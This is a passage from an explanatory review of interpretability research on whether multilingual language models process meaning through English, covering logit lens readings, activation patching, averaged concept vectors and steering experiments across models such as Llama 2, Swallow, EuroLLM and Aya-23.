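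The base model's second language may matter as well. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) applied the logit lens to a newer Swallow model built on Qwen 3, whose training text contained a good deal of Chinese, and found many Chinese tokens in the Swallow model's layers despite its continued pretraining in Japanese. Jinnai looked through the tokens by hand but could not count the Chinese ones reliably, because a single character often belongs to both Chinese and Japanese, so the paper reports only English against non-English. The Kyoto word pairs avoid most of this problem.

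### The month when school starts

The preprint also examines what happens when the two cultures behind a model's training text have different answers to a question. The experimenters asked in Japanese which month the new school term starts in Japan. The answer is 四 ("four", for April).

Asked which month the Japanese school year starts in, Llama 2 correctly answered April, but April appeared only in its last layers. Its middle layers favoured "September" and "nine", the answer for American schools. In Swallow, 九 ("nine") appeared once, at layer 36 of 40. It never appeared in LLM-jp, though a few other numbers did in the early layers. Zhong and colleagues attribute those numbers to noise before the answer has settled, and the same explanation might apply to Swallow's single 九.

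This is a single example, and September may simply be the month that appears most often near "school" in the training text. But it counts against the view that the middle layers settle the answer and the last layers only put it into the right language, because translation would not change nine to four. If the lens reading is right, the last layers of Llama 2 also changed the content of the answer.

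The published version replaces this example with 49 questions about facts that differ from country to country, such as the highest mountain or the official language. The experimenters asked each question with the country named, once in English about the United States and once in, say, Japanese about Japan, and stored the two answers. Then they asked it in Japanese about "our country" and tracked both stored answers through the layers. Llama 2 favoured the American answer through most of the middle layers and moved towards the Japanese one near the last layers. When asked for the official language of "our country", however, it never reached the Japanese answer and output 英語 ("English") instead. Swallow and LLM-jp-3 favoured the Japanese answer from earlier layers. When the prompt was in English, all three models favoured the American answer.

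The comparison mixes up language and content, because the American answer is always in English and the Japanese one always in Japanese. If a middle layer represented Mount Fuji in English letters, it would count for neither answer. A low score for 富士山 therefore does not show that the Japanese fact is missing, though a high score for "McKinley" is fair evidence of American content. Zhong and colleagues consider 49 questions a small number, and they use one country to represent each language, such as Saudi Arabia for Arabic.

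### How much changes when the language changes

If the last layers mostly switch language, the switch itself ought to be visible as a change in the hidden state. The preprint looks for it in Swallow, using 30 pairs of English and Japanese words that are each a single token. In the translation task, English peaked at around layer 25. The experimenters subtracted the hidden state at layer 26 from the one at layer 40 and averaged the difference over all 30 words:

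$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{30} \sum_{i=1}^{30} \left(h_i^{(40)} - h_i^{(26)}\right)$$

Adding $\bar{d}$ to a state at layer 26 that decoded to an English word made the top tokens Japanese. Most of the 5,120 coordinates of $\bar{d}$ were small and a few were large. Zhong and colleagues infer that a small number of dimensions carry the language and that the meaning is spread over the rest. (Their conclusion has the change occurring in "dense dimensions", which contradicts the body of the paper and looks like a slip.)

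One vector works for many words, which supports the view that the model adds language to a concept. The claim about few dimensions has weaker support. Averaging over 30 different words cancels whatever is particular to each word, so the average would contain little meaning whether or not the claim is true. The average also contains everything that changes between layers 26 and 40 regardless of language, such as the general growth of some coordinates with depth. Doing the same subtraction for a task that begins and ends in English would control for these changes, but the preprint doesn't include this control.

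### Aya-23 and its traces of Japanese

A model with two main languages may be a special case. In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) compared Cohere's Aya-23-8B, which was trained on text meant to be balanced across 23 languages, with Llama 3.1-8B and Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B. They ran 54 word-translation tasks from a dataset in 13 languages. At each layer, they added up the lens probabilities of all listed synonyms in each language, then compared the area under each language's curve between models.

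In translation from English to Chinese, layers 20 to 27 of Aya-23 showed several languages, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target. Llama 3.1 showed English almost alone until the final layers. Chinese-LLaMA-2 showed Chinese through most of its layers, even though the prompt word was English. Across all tasks, the paper reports that Aya-23's curves differed significantly from Llama 3.1's for eight of the 13 languages, though it names only seven. The target language significantly affected the curves of 12 languages, compared with seven for the source language.

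The abstract contrasts Aya-23 with models that rely on a single pivot, but English still had significantly higher probabilities than the other languages in Aya-23, and Trinley and colleagues call their hypothesis only partially supported. Their showcase example is also poor evidence about the role of English, because English is the source language there and could be left over from the prompt. Bayazit and colleagues avoided this problem by translating between non-English languages. English was still a competitor in Aya-23, though a weaker one than in Llama 2, and it was weaker again in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. The traces of Japanese are also somewhat uncertain, because a few tokens in the dataset probably belong to both Japanese and Chinese.

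The results for Chinese-LLaMA-2 remain unexplained. The model was made by continued pretraining, and in most such models the Kyoto group found more English than any other language. The two studies used different sizes of the model, different tasks and different ways of scoring a word, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

Trinley and colleagues also looked at individual neurons while Aya-23 read sentences that mixed two languages. The neurons that responded most selectively to these sentences were mainly in the last five layers, 27 to 31. The test compared mixed with unmixed text, so it found neurons for code-mixing rather than for any particular language, as Trinley and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's limitations. The result therefore does not show that the model works without regard to language until the last layers.

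### Chinese words for English sounds

All the evidence so far comes from text prompts, which always contain some language that the middle layers could reproduce, whereas audio may contain none. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, examined Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, which processes audio input with a 48-layer language model. They call it a base model, although its name indicates that it is instruction-tuned; "base" seems to mean that it has had no further training in reasoning about audio.

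They applied the lens at the positions that hold the audio, in layers 17 to 38, and took the top token at each position and layer. This gave 863,770 readings over 948 clips. Of the readings that were real words, 52.6% were English and 38.5% Chinese, with no other language above 4.3%. The clips and prompts were in English. The written question cannot have influenced the readings, because it comes after the audio and each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions.

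At least for music and birds, the Chinese tokens are a response to the sound, rather than frequent tokens that appear whatever the clip. Fan and colleagues checked this with individual words. The Chinese word for "music" was the top token at least once in 30% of the music clips and 6% of the others. Chinese words for birds were 9 to 20 times as common in birdsong clips as in other clips. In one music clip, the word for "music" appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian.

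The 38.5% figure is less informative than it looks. Only 4–30% of the audio positions in a clip carried the relevant concept, so many of the readings behind the figure are probably unrelated to the clip's content. The checks on music and birds do not show what share of those readings is noise, or what language the noise is in. The figure also comes from one model.

The range of layers and the word "workspace" in the paper's subtitle come from Anthropic's work on verbalizable representations. That work divides a model into early layers that take in the input, a middle band, at about 35–80% of the depth, whose contents the model can put into words, and late layers that prepare the output. Fan and colleagues used the same band but replaced Anthropic's Jacobian lens with the plain logit lens, which needs less computation.

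The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that measures how much a small change in each coordinate of that layer's hidden state changes each coordinate of the final hidden state. A Jacobian lens averages this matrix over a collection of texts and multiplies a hidden state by the average before applying the unembedding matrix. Anthropic's researchers used this lens on a Chinese prompt, got English tokens, and took this as a sign that the model was computing in English.

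The output of a Jacobian lens depends heavily on the texts used for the average. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen et al., 2026) fitted one Jacobian lens on English text and another on Chinese text, then applied both to the same hidden states. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, at layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, the English lens returned "London" and the Chinese lens returned 伦敦. Over 80 prompts, the two lenses gave different top tokens in 51–80% of cases, depending on the layer. For 39 of the prompts, the English lens gave mostly Latin script and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese characters. A Jacobian lens would therefore have been no more reliable a guide to the language of the audio readings. The plain logit lens isn't fitted on any texts, so it avoids this problem, but it still has the older problem of mismatched coordinates.

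### A relay of languages without any translation

LLM-jp answers Japanese questions with hardly any English in its middle layers, so English is not a necessary pivot. The lens may have missed some English, but the evidence for an English pivot in Llama 2 comes from the same lens, so doubts about it apply to both results. The results also count against the idea that every model has one default internal language, because LLM-jp's readings moved between English and Japanese when only the languages in the prompt changed.

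It is much less clear that LLM-jp translates *through* Japanese on the way to Chinese. An invented example with two coordinates shows why. The first coordinate stands for the concept MUSIC and the second for the script required, negative for the Latin alphabet and positive for Chinese characters. The model is better at English and Japanese than at French and Chinese, so the scores of "music" (1, −1) and 音楽 (1, 1) depend strongly on the first coordinate. The scores of *musique* (0.5, −1.5) and 音乐 (0.5, 1.5) depend half as much on the first coordinate and more on the second. Scores and probabilities are calculated as before.

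| | State (4, −1) | State (4, 0) | State (4, 1) | State (4, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "music" (English) | 73% | 44% | 10% | 0% |
| 音楽 (Japanese) | 10% | 44% | 73% | 27% |
| *musique* (French) | 16% | 6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 音乐 (Chinese) | 0.8% | 6% | 16% | 73% |

Read from left to right, this is a translation from French to Chinese. The French source leaves the state slightly on the Latin side, and the lens returns English. As later layers push the state towards Chinese characters, the lens returns Japanese and then Chinese. The concept stays at 4 throughout, and nothing is translated into English or Japanese. If the later layers had pushed the same state further towards the Latin side, the lens would have returned English and then French, as with LLM-jp for French targets.

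A single shared concept space, weighted towards whichever languages dominate the training text, would produce most of what these studies found. The middle layers would decode to English in Llama 2, English and Japanese in LLM-jp, and English and Chinese in a Qwen model given recordings of birdsong. Several true pivot languages would produce the same results. Interfering with the Japanese stage could distinguish the two explanations. If LLM-jp really builds 音乐 from 音楽, corrupting the Japanese word should spoil the Chinese answer. The table shows only a vector that passes near a Japanese word, so it contains no word to corrupt.

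## Separating concept from language by activation patching

Unlike the logit lens, activation patching can show what the later layers do with a hidden state. The method copies the state from a source run of a model into a target run to see whether the answer changes. Dumas and colleagues used it on Llama 2 7B to test whether the concept in a translation and the language of the answer can change separately.

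### BOOK, LEMON and four possible answers

In their main example, the source prompt is a German-to-Italian translation of BOOK and the target prompt a French-to-Chinese translation of LEMON. Both have the layout of the *fleur* prompt, with five solved examples and an opening quotation mark at the end. Without any patching, the correct answers are *libro* and 柠檬. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the source prompt and store the hidden state at its last position after some layer $j$.
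2. Run the target prompt up to the same layer and overwrite the hidden state at its last position with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish the target run, and record the probabilities of BOOK and LEMON, each in Italian and in Chinese.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

With $S$ and $T$ for the two prompts and $n_S$ and $n_T$ for their last positions, the second step is

$$h_{n_T}^{(j)}(T) \leftarrow h_{n_S}^{(j)}(S)$$

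The patch changes only the last position, so the remaining layers can still draw on the French-to-Chinese prompt at the earlier positions. The last position therefore starts with what it had received from the German-to-Italian prompt by layer $j$, then receives any further information from the French-to-Chinese prompt.

| Patched layer (of 0–31) | Favoured answer | What the last position already held |
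|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬, LEMON in Chinese | neither language nor concept |
| 12–16 | *limone*, LEMON in Italian | the output language |
| from about 16 | *libro*, BOOK in Italian | the output language and the concept |

These results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. The scoring accepted any translation in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and the experimenters left out pairs whose answers could begin with the same token. The results suggest that Llama 2 determines the output language at about layer 12 and the concept a few layers later. *Limone* is the most informative answer because it is not the correct answer to either prompt, but combines the language of one with the concept of the other.

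Dumas and colleagues checked the first row of the table with nonsense prompts, which might pair CAT in German with DOG in Italian and then OWL in Japanese with SUN in Hindi. These prompts don't indicate which language the answer should be in. Patching their hidden states into layers 0 to 11 still did no harm. Up to that point, the state at the last position seems to mark only where the answer goes.

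In Llama 2, the logit lens finds English words from about the middle of the network, which is layer 16 in the 7B model. By then the last position already encodes the output language, so a lack of that information can't explain the English words. When the output language is Chinese, the information must at first take a form that hardly raises the scores of Chinese words, and later layers have to convert it.

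Language and concept are less clearly separated across layers in other models. The answer corresponding to *limone* had a smaller peak in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. Dumas and colleagues take this to suggest that these models compute language and concept in overlapping layers.

### A different order in factual recall

When a model recalls a fact, the language seems to come later. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) patched hidden states from English prompts into prompts in other languages, again at the last position, in three models trained on multilingual data (XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5).

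One pair of prompts was "France's capital is" and the Spanish for "The official language of France is". When states from the middle layers of XGLM and EuroLLM were patched from an English prompt into a prompt about a different relation in another language, the models often answered the English prompt in that other language, here with *París*. The patched state must have contained the relation "capital of", but not yet the instruction to answer in English.

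Another pair of prompts asked for the capital of France in English and the capital of Germany in Spanish. The patch often produced "Berlin" with its English spelling, which means that the patched state encoded English but not yet the answer. The model therefore encoded the output language just before it retrieved the answer.

Dumas and colleagues describe this as the opposite of the order they found, but the two results differ less than that suggests. The answer comes last in both experiments. In factual recall, the relation, which tells the model what to look up, comes before the language. The counterpart in a translation prompt would be the instruction to translate. Both prompts in the BOOK and LEMON experiment contain that instruction, so patching one into the other cannot show whether "translate" arrives before "into Italian".

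mT5 did not show the separation. It has an encoder that reads the whole prompt first, and its decoder can consult the result at every layer. Relation and language reached the last position at about the same layers, 15 to 21 and 15 to 19. Fierro and colleagues suggest that such a decoder has no need to collect the two at different times, and they leave open whether mT5 entangles them.

### Two hypotheses and an average

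An answer such as *limone* shows that the output language and the concept enter the last position separately. It does not show that BOOK looks the same whether the model read *Buch* or *libro*. Dumas and colleagues consider two hypotheses:

- **H1 (independent):** the model works out the concept, whatever language it came in, and then expresses it in the output language.
- **H2 (entangled):** the model represents something like "BOOK in German" and has to translate it with a procedure specific to German and the output language.

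To translate among ten languages, a model needs ten procedures under hypothesis H1, one per output language, and ninety under H2, one per ordered pair of languages.

First the experimenters moved the patch from the quotation mark to the word itself. They took the hidden states at the last token of *Buch*, from layer $j$ to the end of the network, and inserted them at the last token of the French word for LEMON. For every starting layer up to 15, Llama 2 gave a high probability to 书, the Chinese word for BOOK. Patches that started later failed because the last position in the prompt already contained LEMON. A concept from a German-to-Italian prompt can therefore determine a Chinese answer, but H2 also allows for this, because "BOOK in German" might have triggered the German-to-Chinese procedure.

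To separate the hypotheses, they averaged the states for BOOK over several languages. If H1 holds in its simplest form, $z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell$, the average over $k$ languages is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{C^{\ell_i}} = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging preserves the concept and blends only the language part. Under H2 there is no common $z_C$, so the average would be a mixture of "BOOK in German", "BOOK in Russian" and so on, and a procedure made for one pair of languages should work poorly on it.

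The average came from five source prompts with different language pairs. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The target prompt was again French to Chinese, with 200 prompt pairs. The probability of the correct Chinese word was higher than with a single German-to-Italian source prompt.

In a control experiment, averaging over five German-to-Italian prompts that contained the same word but different solved examples brought no increase, so the benefit came from mixing languages rather than from smoothing out accidents of individual prompts. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Aya 23 8B and Llama 2 70B also did better with the average over languages.

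These translations require only the start of a single word. Writing a definition is a stricter test, since the model has to keep using the patched concept for a whole phrase. Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a few example definitions, such as "Fruit with red or yellow or green skin" for "apple", then replaced the states of the next word with an average and let the model write the definition. A separate model scored how close each definition was in meaning to those in BabelNet. In English, Chinese and French, the definitions were about as good as or better than those Llama 2 wrote from an ordinary prompt.

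Averaged states from translation prompts and from definition prompts gave similar results, which suggests that both tasks use much the same representation of a concept. The French case is weaker evidence than the others because all its translation prompts had English as their input language, so that average never mixed words from different languages.

### Entanglement that an average would hide

H1 and H2 are the two ends of a range. A hidden state can always be written with a third term:

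$$z_{C^\ell} = z_C + z_\ell + e_{C,\ell}$$

The last term, $e_{C,\ell}$, is what is specific to one concept in one language, such as a second meaning of the word. Strict independence means this term is zero. Averaging over languages shrinks it. If the terms for five languages have equal lengths and are orthogonal, their average is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, as long as each term.

Suppose BOOK and LEMON are 10 units apart and each language shifts BOOK by 3 units in its own direction. Each resulting vector is entangled but still much closer to BOOK than to LEMON, and their average is only about 1.3 units from BOOK. The model would handle this average well. The test shows that Llama 2 can use a vector with most of the entanglement removed, but it doesn't show that the vectors the model normally computes are free of entanglement.

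The improvement may even be a sign that concept and language are entangled. If every language supplied exactly the same $z_C$, mixing languages could help only by diluting the language vectors. Dumas and colleagues suggest instead that some languages lead the model to the right concept better than others, and that averaging works like a majority vote. This would help only if the concept part differed between languages. The concept part of *Buch* would then not be quite the same as that of its Spanish or Russian translation, and the simple sum would be an approximation.

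*Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this effect on purpose. A sparse autoencoder breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The paper combines the features for an English description and its Chinese translation, and features that only one of the two texts activates drop out. This is a sensible way to get a cleaner representation of the concept, but it also means that a language-agnostic average can come from inputs that are not themselves language-agnostic.

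The averaging test still makes H2 much less plausible. A French-to-Chinese procedure would have to work on a blend of five languages that doesn't include French. It could do that if the vectors for BOOK lie close together in all these languages, but then it would hardly be specific to French. For common nouns, Llama 2 passes the test of interchangeability, in the sense that later layers can treat concepts from different languages alike. Dumas and colleagues allow that language and concept might be entangled in subtler ways, and that a word such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods, might behave differently.

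The average's gain over a German-to-Italian source may partly reflect the choice of input languages. Chinese was one of the five, so a fifth of the averaged vector came from a prompt that contained the word the model was supposed to produce.

The test has even less to say about English. An English-biased concept space is also shared by all languages, so it would pass.

A lexical pivot could also pass the averaging test. Suppose that Llama 2 forms the English word "book" whenever it reads *Buch*, *libro* or 书. All five vectors would then contain "book", as would their average, and the model could translate that word into Chinese. Leaving English out of the prompts does not prevent this, because on the pivot account the model supplies the English itself. The averaging test checks whether the languages share a representation, and that representation could be an English word.

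### EuroLLM during training

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the averaging test with a design that avoids some of these problems. The study followed EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mainly European languages, through 26 checkpoints, or copies saved at different points in training. English made up 50% of the training text for the first 90% of training and 32.5% after that.

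They combined 398 noun concepts into 256 pairs. The words came from human translations and included both abstract terms and things that can be drawn. A prediction counted only if the whole word was right, whereas Dumas and colleagues had scored the first token. The averages also left out English and both languages of the target prompt. For French to English, this left seven languages, which form 42 ordered pairs. For Chinese answers, the average still included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Mandarin, so the exclusion was not quite complete.

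The baseline for patching was ordinary translation. If a patch was meant to change an Estonian-to-French translation of SKIRT to French *moulin*, "mill", the baseline was how often the model correctly translated the Estonian word for "mill" without patching. For most language pairs, patching did at least as well as ordinary translation at all stages of training. The first checkpoint came after roughly 48 billion of EuroLLM's four trillion tokens, a little over 1%. Many of the earliest outputs were gibberish, however, so the baseline was low at that point.

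Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concept spaces emerge early and that some languages align with them better than others. Patching brought the largest gains for answers in English, smaller ones for Chinese and the smallest for Russian. The languages' shares of the training text follow the same order, with Chinese at 3–4% and Russian at 2–3%. With three output languages, this pattern only suggests a link to training share, and Russian word endings add a further difficulty.

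The input language mattered less under patching than in ordinary translation, as one would expect if the patch supplies a concept the model would otherwise have to extract. But it still had some effect, since results for prompts in Swahili, which EuroLLM was not trained on, fluctuated more than the others, even though the patch overwrote the last token of the Swahili word.

The study also offers some evidence against the lexical pivot. As a control, the experimenters took a patch from a prompt that only required the model to copy an English word. For English answers, this was at first the best patch. For Chinese and Russian answers, it was consistently no better than the patch averaged over non-English languages, and sometimes worse. If the shared representation were simply the English word, this control should have been hard to beat. A defender of the pivot can reply that the comparison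 was unfair, because the English patch was a single vector, while the other was an average over dozens of prompts.

OLMo-2 7B, trained on an English corpus that contains other languages only by accident, gave a different result. The average over non-English languages still worked, but the English patch was generally stronger, especially early in training. In Apertus 8B, whose training text includes 1,811 languages, the two patches were much closer in strength. This looks like a shared space that leans towards English in the model with the most English training. However, both models had to answer in English, which favours the English patch, and there was no control with other output languages.

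### Gains that are changes of behaviour

Körner and colleagues then read the outputs and found that some of the apparent improvement was not better translation. French *avocat* can mean "attorney" or "avocado". EuroLLM translated it as "avocado" before patching, which is also correct, and as "attorney", the meaning on the list, after patching. The average changed the choice because few languages use the same word for both, so only the shared meaning was left. Similarly, the translation of Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow".

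Other gains came on words that the model had copied instead of translating. French *tour* means "tower", but EuroLLM copied it as English "tour". With patching, it answered "tower". The new answer is better, but patching may only have stopped the model from copying a word it could already translate. There is no count of how many gains are of each kind.

These examples suggest another reading of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found. Copying can't explain it, because no French word can pass for a Chinese one, but the choice between meanings might. German *Schloss*, for instance, means either a lock or a castle, whereas Spanish *cerradura* means only a lock. An average that includes the Spanish word would favour LOCK, and the translation would score higher. This is still evidence for a shared space, since meanings from different languages must be comparable for one to outweigh another.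 But on this reading, the improvement comes from combining information rather than from removing noise from a concept that was already the same in every language.

Native speakers also classified the errors under patching and found more partly right answers than completely wrong ones. Typical examples were "dress" for "skirt", "drink" for "liquor" and "foreigners" for "outlander". In Russian, a larger share had the wrong grammatical form. Three annotators agreed reasonably well on a sample of English outputs, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Near misses like "dress" suggest that the average puts the model in the right region of the concept space even when it fails to pick out the exact word. Patching made translation from French and Spanish worse for the rarest words, so the shared space appears to be less reliable for them.

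### Word order before language

Single nouns don't test grammar, so *Separating Syntax from Language* extends the patching method to short phrases, where languages differ in word order. One of its pairs combines an English-to-French prompt for "the green car" with an English-to-Dutch prompt for "the red chair". Both prompts stop just before the first content word of the translation. The noun comes first in the French phrase (*voiture verte*) and the adjective comes first in the Dutch one (*rode stoel*), so the next word reveals the word order, the language and the concept.

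In Llama 3 8B, patching from the Dutch run into the French one changed them one after another:

| Patched layer | Next word | Word order | Language | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early layers | *voiture*, "car" | French | French | green car |
| from 14 | *verte*, "green" | Dutch | French | green car |
| from 17 | *groene*, "green" | Dutch | Dutch | green car |
| from 19 | *rode*, "red" | Dutch | Dutch | red chair |

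The study covers Llama 3, Aya Expanse 8B and mGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on a balanced mix of languages. Besides nouns with adjectives (197 samples), it tests the order of verb and object (154) and the position of modal verbs such as "has to" (31). In eight of the nine combinations of model and construction, word order changed first, then language, then concept. In the other, Llama 3 with verbs and objects, word order and language changed at the same layer.

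The first of these stages is the least certain. Patching raised the probability of a word like *verte*, which has the new word order but the old language, by an average of at most 0.10. In mGPT the increase was 0.02 for nouns with adjectives and rounded to zero for the other two constructions, so two of the eight confirmations depend on effects close to zero. When Aya Expanse received the same French and Dutch pair, word order and language switched together at layer 15. A trial with 27 sentences of natural text also failed to separate the two in Llama 3. The later arrival of the concept is much better supported and agrees with the results of Dumas and colleagues.

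"Syntax" may also be too broad a name for what changes. The patch determines whether the noun or the adjective comes next. A model could settle that order by selecting which English word to translate next, without building a grammatical structure for the phrase.

The logit lens provides the most useful evidence on whether models pivot through English. When Llama 3 translated German *den roten Apfel* into French, its middle layers favoured the English word "apple" over "red". The adjective comes first in both English and German, so the model had apparently adopted French word order while the lens still showed English words. This is hard to reconcile with the model composing the phrase in English and then translating it, but the model could still pivot word by word, translating "apple" into *pomme* before "red" into *rouge*. In mGPT, the lens showed no English in the middle layers.

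Word order in Llama 3 depends partly on a single attention head, a component that moves information from earlier positions. Replacing the head's output with its average for another target language shifted the balance between noun and adjective when the two languages had different word orders, but had little effect on the language of the answer. The shifts were small and disappeared when the original target language was German. The head's average outputs were no more alike for languages with the same word order than for languages with different orders. The head seems to have the same function in several languages without using a common vector for it.

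In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for such heads in the translation of whole sentences. They started from prompts with five solved examples and corrupted them in two ways. In one version, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of languages, so the required language was unclear. In the other, the examples were in the right language but paired each sentence with an unrelated one, so nothing indicated a translation task. They then restored a head's normal output and measured how much the model's prediction of the correct next word recovered. Recovery in the first version shows that the head carries the language, and recovery in the second shows that it carries the correspondence in meaning.

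In Gemma-3 12B, only five to ten heads made a marked difference in each case, fewer than 1% of the total. The top 5% of heads for language and the top 5% for meaning had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. The groups were therefore mostly separate, but about 23% of each also belonged to the other, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Switching off the language heads left the model unable to answer in the right language.

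Much the same heads stood out in all 20 translation directions, which included Swahili and Wolof, but every direction had English as the source or target. The experiment therefore shows that language and meaning are processed largely separately in translation to or from English. It does not test whether translation from French to Chinese would use the same heads.

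## Whether interventions work better in English

Activation patching showed that a model's later layers can use concepts from several languages, but it left open whether one of those languages is privileged. Steering tests this more directly. If a model works in English, or close to it, a change to its activations computed from English text should control a French answer better than one computed from French text. Some experiments have found this, and they are the strongest causal evidence for an English-centric account.

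### How a steering vector works

To push a model towards the topic of animals, a researcher runs it on sentences about animals and on other sentences, averages the hidden states of each set at some layer $j$, and subtracts:

$$v^{(j)} = \bar{h}^{(j)}_{\text{topic}} - \bar{h}^{(j)}_{\text{other}}$$

The result is a steering vector. While the model writes, the researcher adds it to the hidden state at the same layer, multiplied by a weight $\gamma$:

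$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma\, v^{(j)}$$

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of sentences have in common, such as being in English. The resulting vector should represent the topic, plus some incidental features of the chosen sentences. The strength of the intervention depends on both the vector's length and the weight applied to it, so two interventions with the same weight can differ in strength.

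### Content words and grammatical words

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their important choices in a space closest to English, whatever language they read and write. They tested four models on generating whole sentences, rather than single words, in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin.

The first experiment used the logit lens. Each model wrote 720 sentences, and for every word, GPT-4o checked whether the English words that the lens found in the layers included an exact translation or a close synonym. If they did, the word counted as routed through English.

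| Model | Languages listed for training | Mandarin words routed through English |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 1 (English) | 71% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya 23 35B | 23 | 41% |

English equivalents of nouns and verbs often appeared in the models' layers before the words themselves. In Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, this seldom happened with prepositions, determiners and conjunctions. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before *eau*, *lac* and *soleil*, but no English equivalent appeared before *du* or *le*.

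This counts against the idea that a model composes an English sentence and then translates it, because an English sentence would need its own grammatical words. It fits both a word-by-word pivot through English and an English-biased concept space, the latter because a word like *du* has little meaning that could be biased towards English.

The scoring may partly explain the difference between the two kinds of word. *Du* means "of the" and has no single-word English translation, so it is harder to match than *lac*. The measure also detects only English words, so it can't show whether the French word, or a Spanish one, was present in the same layers.

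### Steering four languages with English vectors

For the steering test, Schut and colleagues built a dataset of 72 target words, with ten sentences and ten prompts for each word in each of five languages (the four above and English). The prompts allow other continuations. For example, "They adopted a" could continue with "animal" or "daughter". The researchers generated the material with GPT-4o, and native speakers corrected it.

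The experimenters steered with two vectors at once, one for the topic and one to push the model towards the required language. They chose weights of 5 and 10 for these vectors using a held-out set of five words. A trial succeeded if the sentence contained the target word and the text was coherent and free of stuttering.

English topic vectors generally worked best, even better than vectors built in the prompt's language. Schut and colleagues give the success rates only in a bar chart, so the advantage is hard to state exactly. They report results for the best layers, and on average, steering worked in 20–40% of the layers. English vectors depended least on the choice of layer.

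They argue that vectors from every language would work about equally well if the space were universal. However, the vectors they compared were already very similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 between topic vectors for the same word in different languages. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a shared part and a language-specific part, that all these parts are at right angles to each other, and that the language-specific parts are equally long. The shared part then accounts for 80% of each vector's squared length. The space could therefore be mostly shared and still give English some advantage.

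The test is also too easy for 14 of the dataset's words, including "taxi" and "water", because they are the same in English and Dutch. For these words, an English vector can produce the right Dutch word just by producing the English one. This problem doesn't arise with Mandarin.

Other work supports treating language as something a vector can add. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) added the difference between hidden states in two languages while models learned tasks from examples in the prompt, and accuracy improved across 19 languages. English was always the source language, so the experiment does not show whether another source would have worked as well.

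### Between two prompts about Ottawa

Schut and colleagues also mixed hidden states from two prompts about the same fact, such as "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation, in varying proportions. If concept and language are independent, mixing should change only the language, as in the averaging test of Dumas and colleagues. The results mostly fit this prediction. Accuracy on the mixtures generally lay between the accuracies for the two languages, including for pairs without English. However, neither this test nor the averaging test can rule out some entanglement.

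All four models were most inclined to answer in English, which Schut and colleagues take as further evidence of an English-centric space. But the preference could also arise at the output, if a model answers in English whenever the signal for another language is weak. Circuit studies suggest that models have such a default.

A separate experiment located the facts within the network by adding noise to the country's name until the model no longer gave the correct answer, then restoring one hidden state at a time. Restoring states at similar layers recovered the answer in every language. This suggests that the model uses a common procedure across languages, though states at the same layer may differ in content.

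### The semantic hub

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* makes a broader claim that gives English a smaller role. It proposes that a model places inputs with similar meanings close together, whatever their form, and that researchers can interpret this shared space through the model's dominant training language. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which one brain region integrates information from the senses.

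The basic test used 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs by professional translators. The experimenters measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the two sentences in each pair, then subtracted the average similarity for sentences that did not match. This corrects for anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to point in similar directions even when the sentences are unrelated. Translations were more similar than unmatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This held for Llama 2, Llama 3, the Chinese-made Baichuan 2 and BLOOM, whose training data is more evenly balanced across languages.

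The language decoded from these layers depended on the model. When Llama 3 processed 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages, the lens gave the English translation of the next word a higher probability than the Chinese word from layer 17 until layer 31. When Baichuan 2, which the paper treats as Chinese-dominant, processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens than to English ones. BLOOM showed no clear latent language, and the tokens nearest to its states were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Yet translations were as clearly paired in BLOOM as in the other models, so a shared space does not need a dominant language that the lens can decode.

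The experimenters then moved beyond human languages:

- **Arithmetic:** the state for "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with another value. When Llama 3 predicted a number, the English word was about as probable as the numeral until around layer 25.
- **Code:** at commas in Python lists, the middle layers of Llama 2 favoured "and" over the actual next token.
- **Images:** in LLaVA, a model for images and text, a patch of plain colour decoded to the English name of that colour in up to about 20% of cases.
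- **Audio:** in SALMONN, an audio model, the states for a recording resembled those for its label, such as "duck quacking", more than those for other labels.

These results show that the shared space extends well beyond translation. They provide less evidence about English, since most of the comparisons used only English words. The image result is also modest, because about four in five patches decoded to something else even at the best layers.

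### English words as controls

The same paper tested whether models use this space by changing inputs of other kinds with vectors from English words.

| Input | Change made with English words | Intended effect | Best success rate |
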